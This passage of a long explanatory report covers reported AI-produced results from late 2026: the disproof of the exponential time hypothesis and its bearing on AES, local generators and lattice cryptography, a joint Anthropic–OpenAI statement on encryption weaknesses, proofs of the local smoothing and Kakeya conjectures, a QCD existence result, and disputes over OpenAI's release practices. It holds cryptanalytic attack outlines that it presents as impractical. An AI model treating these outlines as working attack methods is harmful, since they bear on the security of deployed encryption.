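Trying every input takes about 2^n evaluations of f. The new bound is better only if s, the number of gates in the circuit, is below about n√log n, up to a constant factor. That is close to a constant number of gates per input bit. With n log n gates, the new bound's exponent is about n√log n, compared with n for trying every input.

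Real ciphers use many more gates than that. For work on secure computation, researchers at the University of Bristol published a 33,616-gate circuit for AES-128, the standard cipher with a 128-bit key. The square root of log₂ 33,616 is about 3.9, so even with a hidden constant of 1 the bound is about 2^8,700, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. Only 6,800 of the gates are "and" gates, but counting only those still gives a bound of about 2^1,900. The bound would fall to 2^128 only if the whole cipher fit in about 375 gates, or about three per key bit.

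Longer keys would not help the attacker much. If designers enlarged AES but kept its 263 gates per key bit, the bound would beat exhaustive search only for keys of at least about 2^69,000 bits. This estimate sets the constants in the bound to 1, and the crossover points showed that the true constants are much larger.

### Functions with very small circuits

The bounds rule out exponential security for functions that have circuits with O(n) gates. They imply that an attacker can invert such a function in 2^{O(n/√log n)} time, which is less than 2^{cn} for any constant c > 0 once n is large enough.

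Cryptographers have looked for such functions because they are cheap to compute. In 2000 Oded Goldreich proposed a well-known candidate, which *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) lists under the title *Candidate one-way functions based on expander graphs*. Each output bit depends on only a constant number d of input bits, and a highly connected graph determines which ones. All the output bits use the same rule, for example

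x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ (x₄ ∧ x₅).

Encoding this function as a SAT formula requires no gate variables. Each known output bit rules out 16 of the 32 settings of its five inputs, and each excluded setting takes one clause of five literals. With n output bits, the attacker gets a 5-SAT formula with n variables and 16n clauses, so OpenAI's bound of 2^{O(n/√log n)} applies directly.

Local pseudorandom generators have the same weakness. They use rules of this kind to stretch a random n-bit seed into a longer string that should look random. A generator that turns n bits into 2n can produce at most 2^n of the 2^{2n} possible strings, so a truly random string almost never has a seed. An attacker can count a string's seeds and guess that it is random if there are none. The attack takes 2^{O(n log log n/√log n)} time even if the output has n^{1.2} bits or more, because the general bound holds for any number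 of clauses.

Strassle and Subercaseaux's simulation of nondeterministic machines also extends the loss to functions that a multitape Turing machine computes in O(n) steps. Given an output y of such a function f, a nondeterministic machine can guess an input x, compute f(x) and compare it with y in O(n) steps, so the simulation inverts f in 2^{O(n/√log n)} time.

Exponentially hard one-way functions may still exist, but computing them takes circuits with at least on the order of n√log n gates. This requirement is modest, but nobody can currently prove that a given function meets it. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* notes that no superlinear lower bound on circuit size is known for any function in NP.

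Cryptographers who need more than protection against polynomial-time attackers often assume subexponential security, meaning that attacks take at least 2^{n^δ} time for some constant δ between 0 and 1. The new algorithms do not contradict this weaker assumption, even for Goldreich's function, because the exponents in their running times eventually exceed n^δ for every such δ.

### Results that used related hypotheses

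Complexity theorists also use hardness assumptions for derandomization, the replacement of an algorithm's random choices with deterministic ones. One such assumption was the nondeterministic version of ETH, which says that even a machine that can guess needs exponential time to certify that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. That is also false, because a deterministic count of zero solutions certifies this without taking exponential time. Researchers had used this assumption to show that derandomization is equivalent to certain circuit lower bounds, but their proof also works with a much weaker version.

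The derandomization premise of Chen, Rothblum, Tell and Yogev, which Brunner and colleagues compare with Li's hypotheses, is still open. It concerns formulas with quantifiers, and the new algorithms handle only formulas without alternating quantifiers.

Fine-grained cryptography has the more modest goal of finding schemes that take an honest user about N steps, say, and an attacker about N². Nogler, Sheffield and Xi explain in *Breaking Fine-Grained Cryptography (and How We Might Fix It)* (2026) that researchers hoped to base such schemes on problems like k-SUM and k-OV, without assuming that ordinary one-way functions exist. Alman, Huang and Yeo had already made this difficult for k-SUM in 2025 by showing that if one-way functions do not exist, k-SUM is easier on random inputs than hypothesized. The faster 3SUM algorithm of October 2026 is a smaller setback, because it saves an attacker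 very little work.

### Factoring and elliptic curves

The security of RSA, a public-key system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Factoring was never as hard as ETH claimed 3-SAT to be. For decades the best algorithm, the number field sieve, has taken roughly 2^{n^{1/3}} time on n-bit numbers, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Translating factoring into 3-SAT would be slower than using the sieve. Even if multiplication took only one gate per bit and the hidden constant were 1, the 3-SAT bound for a 2,048-bit number would be about 2^617, while the usual estimate for the sieve is about 2^112.

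Elliptic-curve systems are a more interesting case because the standard attack on a well-chosen curve takes about 2^{n/2} steps, which is exponential. The attacker has to find how many times someone added a point on the curve to itself. Checking a guess by the usual method takes about n point additions on n-bit numbers, which requires at least about n² gates. For n = 256, that gives a bound of at least 2^16,384 steps, compared with 2^128 for the standard attack. A better encoding could reduce this figure, and researchers have started looking for one. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) relies on a contraction theorem that appears in two preprints, one on elliptic curves and one on ETH.

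### Lattice problems

The main post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are based on lattice problems. Most of these standards use learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret vector from linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. The assumption that LWE is hard does not depend on ETH. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes a reduction by Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev from worst-case problems on a special class of lattices to Ring-LWE, a structured form of LWE. Random instances of Ring-LWE are therefore hard if those lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. Nobody has proved a similar connection between the worst-case hardness of 3-SAT and the existence of one-way functions.

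The disproof of ETH has led to new attacks on lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, mentions recent attacks that use OpenAI's result against structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time.

Smart's document, which ChatGPT wrote with "a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, shows how such an attack can work. In ordinary LWE, n equations contain n² random coefficients, so a direct encoding is far too large. In Ring-LWE, the secret and the public data are polynomials, and a single product of two polynomials gives n equations from only n coefficients. Smart encodes this product in a tensor network whose size is linear in n. If the secret's coefficients are all 0 or 1, the attack takes

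2^{O(mnr/√log(mnr))}

time, where m is the number of products the attacker sees and r is the number of bits it keeps from each coefficient. If each error is equally likely to be any of W consecutive integers, one product and r = ⌈log₂ W⌉ + 2 are enough. The chance that any wrong secret also fits is then at most 2^{−n}. The attack is subexponential if log W grows more slowly than √log n.

For n = 256 and five possible errors, r is 5 and mnr is 1,280. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the bound is about 2^398, worse than trying all 2^256 secrets. Smart says the contraction algorithm's huge minimum sizes rule out any concrete crossover point. Smart presents the work as a derivation for review, not a practical attack.

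Researchers had also found subexponential algorithms for some forms of LWE without using SAT. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) presented one on 29 September, almost a month before the announcements. The algorithm takes 2^{Θ(n/ln ln n)} time on unstructured LWE if, for example, the modulus is polynomial in n and the errors are smaller than any fixed power of n. Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM, the US standard for post-quantum key exchange.

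Harder lattice problems have their own exponential-time hypothesis. *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime* (2026) states it for finding a fairly short vector in an N-dimensional lattice: for any polynomial approximation factor, this takes at least 2^{εN} time for some ε > 0. The new SAT algorithms do not obviously refute the hypothesis, because a general lattice takes N² numbers to describe and a SAT formula encoding the problem would be at least that large.

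### The joint statement of 5 December

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

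OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the US government about the encryption flaws, and it issued mixed warnings on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. But in its own notice that day, the NSA described the findings as a serious danger to the encryption that protects sensitive data.

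Many readers confused these weaknesses with results from papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had shared in November. The results included a quantum algorithm for the structured lattices behind ML-KEM. It takes n^{O(log n)} time on lattices built from a fixed number of components of size n. This is far less than 2^{n/√log n}, but ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and becomes more secure by adding components. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG treats these papers as separate from the attacks that use the disproof of ETH, and the two companies say that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the papers.

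The joint statement does not mention ETH or satisfiability, and there is no public evidence that the weaknesses are connected to the disproof. They are unlikely to come from the published SAT algorithms, which are useless at the key sizes that websites and banks use. A weakness serious enough to speed up a migration must come from a much faster method. That method could share ideas with the SAT algorithms, but nobody outside the companies and the governments they have briefed can check.

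*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces many of the early rumours to a misreading of Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that some of the labs' unpublished algorithms would break cryptosystems in use.

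## The two other results in OpenAI's release: wave focusing and quantum field theory

OpenAI announced two other results with its disproof of ETH, and neither concerns satisfiability. One proves the local smoothing conjecture, a limit on how much waves can focus that Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The proof also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The other result proves that quantum chromodynamics (QCD) and some related theories of particle physics exist as rigorous mathematical objects.

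### How waves focus

The wave equation, ∂²u/∂t² = Δu, describes waves that travel at a fixed speed, here 1. The term Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in the d directions of space.

Suppose a wave of height 1 fills a thin spherical shell of radius 1 and thickness 1/R, and moves inward. After one unit of time, it collapses into a ball of radius about 1/R. The integral of the square of the height stays roughly constant while the volume falls from about 1/R to about 1/R^d, so the height rises to about R^{(d−1)/2}. In three dimensions with R = 1,000, the wave becomes about 1,000 times higher.

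Analysts measure such peaks with the L^p norm, the p-th root of the integral of |u|^p. A larger p gives more weight to high values. For the collapsing shell, the L^p norm grows by a factor of about

R^{(d−1)(1/2−1/p)}.

Differentiating a wave with frequency R multiplies its size by about R, so analysts call growth by a factor of R^((d−1)(1/2−1/p)) a loss of (d−1)(1/2−1/p) derivatives. Juan Peral proved that no wave loses more than this at any fixed time.

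The peak lasts only for a time of about 1/R. Averaged over a unit of time, it therefore contributes a factor of R^{−1/p} less to the norm, which amounts to a gain of 1/p derivatives. The wave is also fairly high just before and after the peak, however. At a time s from the peak, it fills a shell of radius s at height s^{−(d−1)/2}, and the integral of |u|^p over space is about

s^{(d−1)(1−p/2)}/R.

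Most of the total over time comes from the peak if p is above 2d/(d−1), and from times when the wave is spread out if p is below it. At p = 2d/(d−1), the critical exponent, every scale of s between 1/R and 1 contributes equally.

Sogge's conjecture is that no wave does much worse than this example on average. For initial data f, the precise inequality is

‖u‖_{L^p(ℝ^d × [1,2])} ≤ C ‖f‖_{W^{s,p}}, with s = max{0, (d−1)/2 − d/p} + ε,

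for every finite p ≥ 2 and every ε > 0. The norm on the left covers all of space and the times from 1 to 2. The norm on the right is roughly the L^p norm of f after taking s derivatives, and C does not depend on f. (The solutions here are half-waves, which combine to give every solution of the wave equation.) For p at or above the critical exponent, s is smaller than the fixed-time loss by 1/p − ε. In three dimensions with R = 1,000 and p = 4, the norm can grow by a factor of about 32 at one instant, but only by about 6 on average, apart from the small allowance for ε.

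### The position before October 2026

Thomas Wolff was the first to prove a gain of nearly 1/p derivatives, in the plane for p > 74. He divided the frequencies into narrow sectors by direction and compared waves at successively finer scales. Jean Bourgain and Ciprian Demeter later proved a sharp inequality for such sectors, which gave the conjectured gain in every dimension for p ≥ 2(d+1)/(d−1). Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang reached the critical exponent in the plane in 2019.

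In higher dimensions a gap remained. The table lists the smallest p for which the gain of nearly 1/p was known.

| Dimension d | Conjectured, 2d/(d−1) | Bourgain and Demeter | Best result before OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.67 |

The figures in the last column come from Gan, He, Li and Wu for d = 3 and d = 5, and from Xiangyu Wang for d = 4. Their methods also cover waves on curved spaces. In odd dimensions, these figures are the best that hold on all such spaces, so any proof of the full conjecture had to use a property special to flat space.

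### The auxiliary equation

OpenAI's model found its proof on 18 October 2026, and the Lean version was ready the next day. In November, Xiangyu Wang wrote out the argument for harmonic analysts, who study functions by breaking them into waves, in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026). ChatGPT and Claude helped with the explanations. Wang expected many harmonic analysts to be unfamiliar with the partial differential equation at the centre of the proof.

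The main step is an estimate at the critical exponent, p_c = 2d/(d−1), for waves with frequencies near R:

‖u‖_{L^{p_c}} ≤ C (log(2+R))^{2/p_c} ‖f‖_{L^{p_c}}.

A power of log R is smaller than R^ε for large R, so this loss is harmless. Standard arguments extend the bound to other values of p and then to all frequencies. Some logarithmic loss is unavoidable because about log R scales contribute equally to the collapsing shell, which adds a factor of (log R)^{1/p_c}. The proved bound is therefore within a factor of (log R)^{1/p_c} of the best possible.

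The proof first filters the wave by direction. Replacing x by x + ia in the simple wave e^{ikx} gives e^{−ka}e^{ikx}, so shifting a coordinate by an imaginary amount weakens different frequencies by different factors. Shifts along light rays preserve the part of the wave travelling in a chosen direction and weaken the other parts by a factor that is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) function of the difference in slope. Two extra real variables for each of the d + 1 coordinates of space and time control the filter, so the argument uses 3(d + 1) real coordinates in total, or 12 for waves in three-dimensional space.

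The proof uses the filtered wave to construct a symmetric matrix at each point of the larger space. These matrices are positive semidefinite (they have no negative eigenvalues), and each column of the matrix field has zero divergence, like the velocity of an incompressible fluid. One diagonal entry, μ, measures the square of the filtered wave. The proof adds all the filtered frequencies before squaring, so μ depends on how they reinforce or cancel one another.

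The auxiliary equation turns μ into a quantity with the critical power. It is a Monge–Ampère equation, a type of equation that prescribes the determinant of a function's matrix of second derivatives. The proof fixes the time coordinate and its two extra variables, and solves for a function φ of the remaining variables:

det H(B + φ) = λμ, with φ = 0 on the boundary.

H is a version of the matrix of second derivatives whose entries are quaternions. Each space coordinate and its two extra variables form a quaternion without its fourth component, so H is a d × d matrix instead of a 3d × 3d one. λ is a very large constant, and B is a fixed background function for which H(B) has a single nonzero eigenvalue, about the size of λ.

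The critical exponent comes from counting eigenvalues. The determinant is the product of d eigenvalues, and the background supplies one of size λ. The other d − 1 must therefore have a product of about μ, so a typical one is about μ^{1/(d−1)}. They determine how far φ dips below zero, which makes −φ proportional to μ^{1/(d−1)} at a given length scale. The proof then defines an energy as the integral of (−φ)μ, which behaves like the integral of

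μ^{1 + 1/(d−1)} = μ^{d/(d−1)}.

Since μ is the square of a wave, this measures the wave to the power 2d/(d−1). Without the background, the same count would give the power 2(d+1)/d, which is 8/3 in three dimensions instead of the required 3.

### From the energy to a bound over time

The energy depends on three variables, the time t and its two extra variables, written together as τ. Because the columns of the matrix field have zero divergence, integration by parts gives a formula for the energy's Laplacian, the sum of its second derivatives in these three variables. One term in the formula is a determinant that can be positive or negative. The proof adds a correction to the energy that cancels this term exactly and changes the energy by no more than a constant factor. The remaining terms either have a favourable sign or describe a flow through the boundary, where the Gaussian filter makes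 the wave very small. The corrected energy F satisfies

ΔF ≤ VF, with V = C|τ|^{−2} e^{−cR|τ|},

and V is negligible once |τ| is much larger than 1/R.

If V were zero everywhere, the value of F at any point would be at least its average over any sphere around that point. Such a function can have tall, narrow peaks, as a focusing wave requires, but its value at one point limits its average nearby. The full argument compares F at time 0 with F over the times from 1 to 2. It starts at |τ| ≈ 1/R, where F is close to the p_c-th power of the wave's norm up to a scaling factor. It then moves out to |τ| ≈ 1 and comes back. Each step introduces a factor of log R, because solutions of Laplace's equation in the plane that depend only on |τ| have the form a + b log|τ|. These factors are the two logarithms in the main estimate.

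Many ingredients of OpenAI's proof had precedents. Denis Serre had proved an inequality for positive matrix fields with divergence-free columns, also by solving a Monge–Ampère equation. In the simplest case, it reduces to the isoperimetric inequality, which in the plane bounds the area of a convex region with perimeter P by P²/(4π). If the matrix is μ times the identity in d dimensions, Serre's inequality controls the integral of μ^{d/(d−1)}, the same power as in OpenAI's proof. Semyon Alesker had studied the quaternionic equation, and the correction to the energy resembles one that Toshiki Mabuchi introduced in complex geometry. Judging by Wang's account, the new contribution is the construction that connects these tools to the wave equation.

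Wang suggests that this approach succeeded where the older ones had stalled because it loses less information about how waves cancel. The older approaches compare waves scale by scale, which produces a chain of inequalities, and each can lose some of that information. In OpenAI's proof, even the interference between two individual waves satisfies its own conservation law, and the energy formula is exact until the proof discards the term with a favourable sign.

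The proof uses the flatness of space in the imaginary shifts. With constant coefficients, the wave equation has exact exponential solutions that extend to complex values of space and time, and the shifted waves satisfy the same equation. On a general curved space, neither fact holds in the form the proof needs.

### From waves to Kakeya sets

A Kakeya set in d-dimensional space is a compact set that contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Sōichi Kakeya asked in 1917 for the smallest figure in which a needle of length 1 can turn through a full circle. A disc of diameter 1 has area 0.78, and a three-cusped curve called a deltoid encloses 0.39. Kakeya thought the deltoid was optimal, but Abram Besicovitch showed that the area can be as small as one likes, and he also found Kakeya sets with zero area. His method cuts a triangle into slivers and slides them over one another, which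 reduces the area to about 1/ℓ after ℓ rounds of halving.

The Kakeya conjecture is that these sets nevertheless always have the full dimension d. For one common definition of dimension, this means that for every ε > 0, the set of points within distance δ of a Kakeya set has volume at least cδ^ε, where c > 0 does not depend on δ. The volume may tend to zero as δ shrinks, but only more slowly than any fixed positive power of δ. Roy Davies proved the conjecture in the plane in 1971. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in three dimensions in 2025, in three papers totaling more than 300 pages.

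Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture through two other conjectures. The Bochner–Riesz conjecture concerns rebuilding a function from its frequencies up to some limit N. Charles Fefferman showed in 1971 that a sharp cutoff at N fails in two or more dimensions for every L^p norm except p = 2. Bochner and Riesz's remedy is to multiply each frequency ξ by (1 − |ξ/N|²)^δ, where δ is now the smoothness of the cutoff. For p > 2, the conjecture is that this works whenever

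δ > max{0, d(1/2 − 1/p) − 1/2}.

Since (1 − |ξ/N|²)^δ depends only on the length of ξ, the softened cutoff is a weighted sum of half-waves at different times. With N scaled to 1, times near T have a total weight of about T^{−δ}. Local smoothing limits the wave's average growth over those times to T^s, so the contributions have a finite sum if δ > s. Without its ε, the exponent s in Sogge's conjecture equals the Bochner–Riesz threshold.

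Terence Tao proved that the Bochner–Riesz conjecture implies Elias Stein's restriction conjecture. In one form, the restriction conjecture is that every sum of waves e^{ix·ω} with bounded amplitudes and frequencies ω on a sphere in d-dimensional space has a finite L^q norm for q > 2d/(d−1). When the amplitudes are equal, the sum decays like |x|^{−(d−1)/2}, so its L^q norm is finite exactly in this range. Stein's conjecture is therefore that no other bounded amplitudes require a larger q.

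The last implication, due to Beckner, Carbery, Semmes and Soria, uses small patches of the sphere. The waves from one patch can concentrate in a long, thin tube that points in the patch's direction, and changing their phases moves the tube sideways. One can therefore arrange the tubes like the segments of a Kakeya set. Scale the picture so that the tubes have length 1, width R^{−1/2} and a total volume of about 1. With random signs, the restriction conjecture limits the integral of

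(number of tubes at x)^{d/(d−1)}

to about R^ε. If the tubes together occupied only a volume V, an average of 1/V tubes would overlap at each point they covered, and the integral would be at least V^{−1/(d−1)}. So V cannot be smaller than about R^{−(d−1)ε}, which is the lower bound that the Kakeya conjecture requires.

Shortly before OpenAI's proof, Sogge (2026) surveyed these problems in *The Work of Hong Wang* to mark Wang's Fields Medal. He described the Bochner–Riesz conjecture as still open in three or more dimensions, more than fifty years after Lennart Carleson and Per Sjölin solved the planar case. He also described Wang and Zahl's theorem as the first proof of one of the main conjectures in this family above two dimensions. OpenAI's proof settles all of these main conjectures in every dimension and includes a new proof of Wang and Zahl's theorem by a very different method.

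### What it means for a quantum field theory to exist

Physicists often calculate with a quantum field theory by starting from particles that do not interact and adding the effects of interactions as small corrections. This works badly when the interactions are strong. For example, Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) explains that most of the proton's mass comes from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside it. To calculate that mass, physicists replace continuous spacetime with a lattice, a grid of points. On a finite lattice, the theory becomes an integral over a finite number of variables, and a computer can estimate that integral.

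To prove that the theory exists, mathematicians have to recover continuous spacetime. A standard way is to show that the predictions converge as the lattice spacing shrinks to zero and the lattice grows without limit. The limit must also obey the basic rules of relativity and quantum mechanics, which have been written down as axioms. Finally, the particles in the limit must still interact. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin showed that they do not for the simplest candidate in four dimensions, a single field that interacts with itself. Mathematicians had built interacting theories in two and three dimensions by the 1970s, but not in four (three of space and one of time).

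OpenAI's model proved the existence of interacting four-dimensional theories that contain gauge fields, which carry forces, and fermions, the particles that make up matter. According to Zhang, these theories include QCD and a unified completion of the Standard Model.

Physicists already had a strong reason to expect that QCD exists. Its force becomes weaker at shorter distances, a property called asymptotic freedom, so the finest details of the lattice should be the easiest to control. The Standard Model also contains a force, closely related to electromagnetism, that becomes stronger at shorter distances and so may have no interacting limit on its own. This is probably why the result concerns a unified completion, a larger theory with better short-distance behaviour that could contain the Standard Model's forces.

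### One half of a Millennium Prize problem

Yang–Mills theory generalizes electromagnetism to forces whose carriers interact with one another. A symmetry group, called the gauge group, determines the force. QCD is a Yang–Mills theory with quarks added, while pure Yang–Mills theory has only the force carriers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that, for every compact simple gauge group, pure Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap.

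A theory has a mass gap if every state other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy more than empty space. Light has no mass gap, because a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. The equations of Yang–Mills theory also describe massless force carriers, but physicists expect these to combine into particles with mass. nLab, an online reference work for mathematics and physics, relates the gap to confinement, which keeps quarks bound inside particles such as protons.

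OpenAI's announced result covers existence but not the mass gap, so it does not fully solve the prize problem. Existence has to come first, because a theory's energies have no precise meaning until someone has constructed the theory. A construction could leave the mass gap unproved if it controlled the theory well at short distances but not at long ones, where the particles with mass should appear.

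The Yang–Mills proof dates from 9 September, the QCD proof from 18 September and the Lean check from 16 October, but OpenAI released none of them with its announcement, so outside readers could not see which axioms the formal theorem includes, whether it covers every gauge group, or how the model controlled the limit. These details matter more than the wording of the ETH theorem did, because formally defining a quantum field theory involves many more choices than defining 3-SAT.

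### Craig's lattice construction

OpenAI's existence proof is easy to confuse with a separate result from the same autumn, Nathaniel Craig's construction of a candidate version of the Standard Model on a lattice. Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, published it in October as the preprint *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026) and described it on 15 November in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. He had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every case he needed. Newsroom America reports that the model GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof.

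The difficulty is that the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. A lattice tends to produce both kinds. In one dimension with spacing a, for example, the natural replacement for the derivative of ψ is

(ψ(x + a) − ψ(x − a))/2a.

It multiplies a wave e^{ikx} by i sin(ka)/a, which is close to the correct factor, ik, when k is small. But sin(ka) is also zero at k = π/a, where its slope has the opposite sign. The lattice theory therefore contains a second particle that moves in the opposite direction, the one-dimensional counterpart of a right-handed partner.

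Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger had found a method, called overlap fermions, that keeps only the left-handed particles, but it left the phase of the fermions' contribution to the integral undetermined. Martin Lüscher determined the phase for theories like electromagnetism, but for the full Standard Model the problem stayed open for more than 25 years. Craig solved it by comparing the fermions on finer and finer lattices. He extended the gauge field from the original lattice to the space between its points, so the same field could act on the fermions at every scale.

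Edward Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, credits Craig with overcoming the difficulties generally enough to include the Standard Model. Witten also describes a variant, which Stephen Hsu proposed independently, that avoids lattice fermions. It extends the gauge field into continuous space and places ordinary continuum fermions there, for which a known formula gives the phase. This works for any gauge group and any set of fermions whose quantum effects are consistent with the gauge symmetry. A computer could in principle carry out the calculation, but the standard simulation method, Monte Carlo sampling, is unsuitable because it needs positive weights and the fermions' contribution is not positive.

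Both constructions define the theory at a fixed lattice spacing, which gives physicists a precise starting point for taking the continuum limit. OpenAI's withheld proofs concern the limit itself, for QCD and for a larger theory that completes the Standard Model. Craig's paper ends by saying that a definition of the interacting continuum theory "remains open", although OpenAI's model had produced its QCD proof in September.

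## How complexity theorists responded, and the dispute over human expertise

Complexity theorists accepted within days that ETH was false, but they disagreed about how much of the earlier research the disproof invalidated. This came during a wider dispute, begun in August, over how OpenAI chose, credited and released its mathematical results.

### Who was surprised

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the disproof the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years, according to the Chinese news report *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (凤凰网, 2026). He was praising his own employer's work, but most researchers had reason to be surprised too, because decades of better 3-SAT algorithms had lowered the constant in the exponent without achieving subexponential running time.

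Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, the three experts OpenAI asked to examine the proof, had less reason to be surprised, since all three had openly doubted ETH for years.

Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that ETH was "toast". He also called a new book by his co-blogger Bill Gasarch, Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi "badly timed", because it teaches readers to prove lower bounds from hypotheses such as ETH. Demaine was soon among the MIT researchers who proposed a return to SH in place of ETH.

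Gasarch responded by publishing his old notes on why people believed such conjectures. "It's dated, but that's the point", he wrote on Computational Complexity. In the notes he said he thought that 3SUM has no algorithm much faster than n² and that all-pairs shortest paths has none much faster than n³. Both opinions were known to be wrong by the time he posted the notes on 1 November.

Scott Aaronson, who had proposed Weak ETH the day after the announcements, was more astonished by later results. He wrote *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) on 25 November in response to AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The night before, he had learned that OpenAI had proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. He had long doubted his colleagues' confidence that ω = 2, but had expected any proof that ω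 > 2 to be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP. Such a proof has to rule out every faster algorithm, whereas the disproof of ETH only had to produce one.

### Was earlier research "irrelevant"?

In a headline, *WIRED* called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, cite the headline and reject it, arguing that many ETH-based lower bounds survive under SH with slightly smaller exponents. Michael Lampis had made the same point the day after the announcements.

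For bounds that came from ETH, the evidence supports the MIT group. Their main table has 19 rows of well-known lower bounds, and every row keeps its old exponent up to an arbitrarily small loss in the power. For example, ETH ruled out solving Independent Set in 2^{o(k²)} time on graphs of rank-width k (a measure of how complicated a graph's connections are), while SH rules out 2^{O(k^{2−ε})} time. Four rows lose a logarithmic factor that they had under ETH. The group chose the examples, but their theorem applies to any reduction with a suitable blowup.

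These bounds survive only in the sense that they now follow from a different unproved conjecture, and the failure of the first conjecture is a reason to be less sure of the second. The reductions themselves, such as the proof that 3-SAT translates into 3-Coloring with linear blowup, never depended on either conjecture and remain correct.

*WIRED*'s headline is more accurate about the quadratic lower bounds that relied on SETH. SH cannot replace SETH in these bounds because it permits a 2^{0.9n} algorithm for k-SAT, so it does not imply that edit distance takes nearly N² steps. But "irrelevant" is too strong, since the reductions still show that a much faster algorithm for edit distance would give one for Orthogonal Vectors.

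Many famous problems are also no easier than before. Fortnow pointed out that the disproof does not help with Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman, because translating either into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The fastest known methods still take about 2^{n/2} steps for Subset Sum and 2^n for Traveling Salesman. An anonymous reader replied with a proposal for a new complexity class, "LNP", containing the problems that translate into SAT with only linear growth, which would separate the problems that became easier from those that did not.

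Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, charges instead that complexity theory had lost touch with practice long before the disproof. His history starts in 1965, when Jack Edmonds found a method for pairing up as many vertices of a graph as possible and wanted to call it efficient. Edmonds noted that the dictionary defines the word as "adequate in operation or performance", and settled on "good". Recht argues that later theorists solved the puzzles their formal models created and forgot the problem the models were meant to address.

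The disproof of ETH is a good example for Recht because it is a landmark by the standards of the theory but useless for any formula that a computer could store. That lack of practical use also limits the practical harm that a false hypothesis could have done. ETH discouraged people from looking for algorithms that exist, such as a subexponential one for Cluster Editing, but the ones they have since found are far too slow to use.

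### The case for expert-led review

OpenAI justified its shepherds by arguing that a model's output becomes science only when people understand it. The best evidence for this is from its 6 October release, which included a proof of the unique games conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages he received that night from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for years. The paper had a Lean certificate, but she found it "impossible to read it without AI help". She had to ask Astra, an OpenAI model, to state clearly what one central construction achieved, and Astra assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper.

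One of her complaints shows why expertise still matters after Lean has accepted a proof. She wrote that the paper cited earlier methods "without discussing why it can be used despite impossibility results". A specialist knows which approaches such results rule out, and wants to know why the new proof still works. Someone who cannot explain this will struggle to tell which other problems the method might solve.

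People quickly wrote expositions of the ETH disproof. Shiva Kintali, an AI architect at Nvidia, cut OpenAI's argument to 22 pages and added worked examples so that other researchers could follow it. Like Ryan O'Donnell, he worked outside the group OpenAI had recruited. Their expositions are therefore better evidence that human explanation is valuable than that a company needs to organize it.

The shepherds had the advantage of being able to advise OpenAI before publication. OpenAI had also made the 6 October release on the advice of a group of mathematicians and scientists, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. But recommending the release of 372 results is a much smaller task than preparing specialists to read each of them.

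### Secrecy, timing and unpaid work

Critics accepted that people should understand the proofs but objected to the terms on which OpenAI asked for help. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (5 November 2026) argued that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems two months after its first advances.

The October release gives this complaint substance. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted what OpenAI had disclosed four days after the release:

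| Item | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Results released | 372 |
| Results that OpenAI described as full solutions | 63% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Results published with their prompts | 10 |
| Proofs already withdrawn | 3 |
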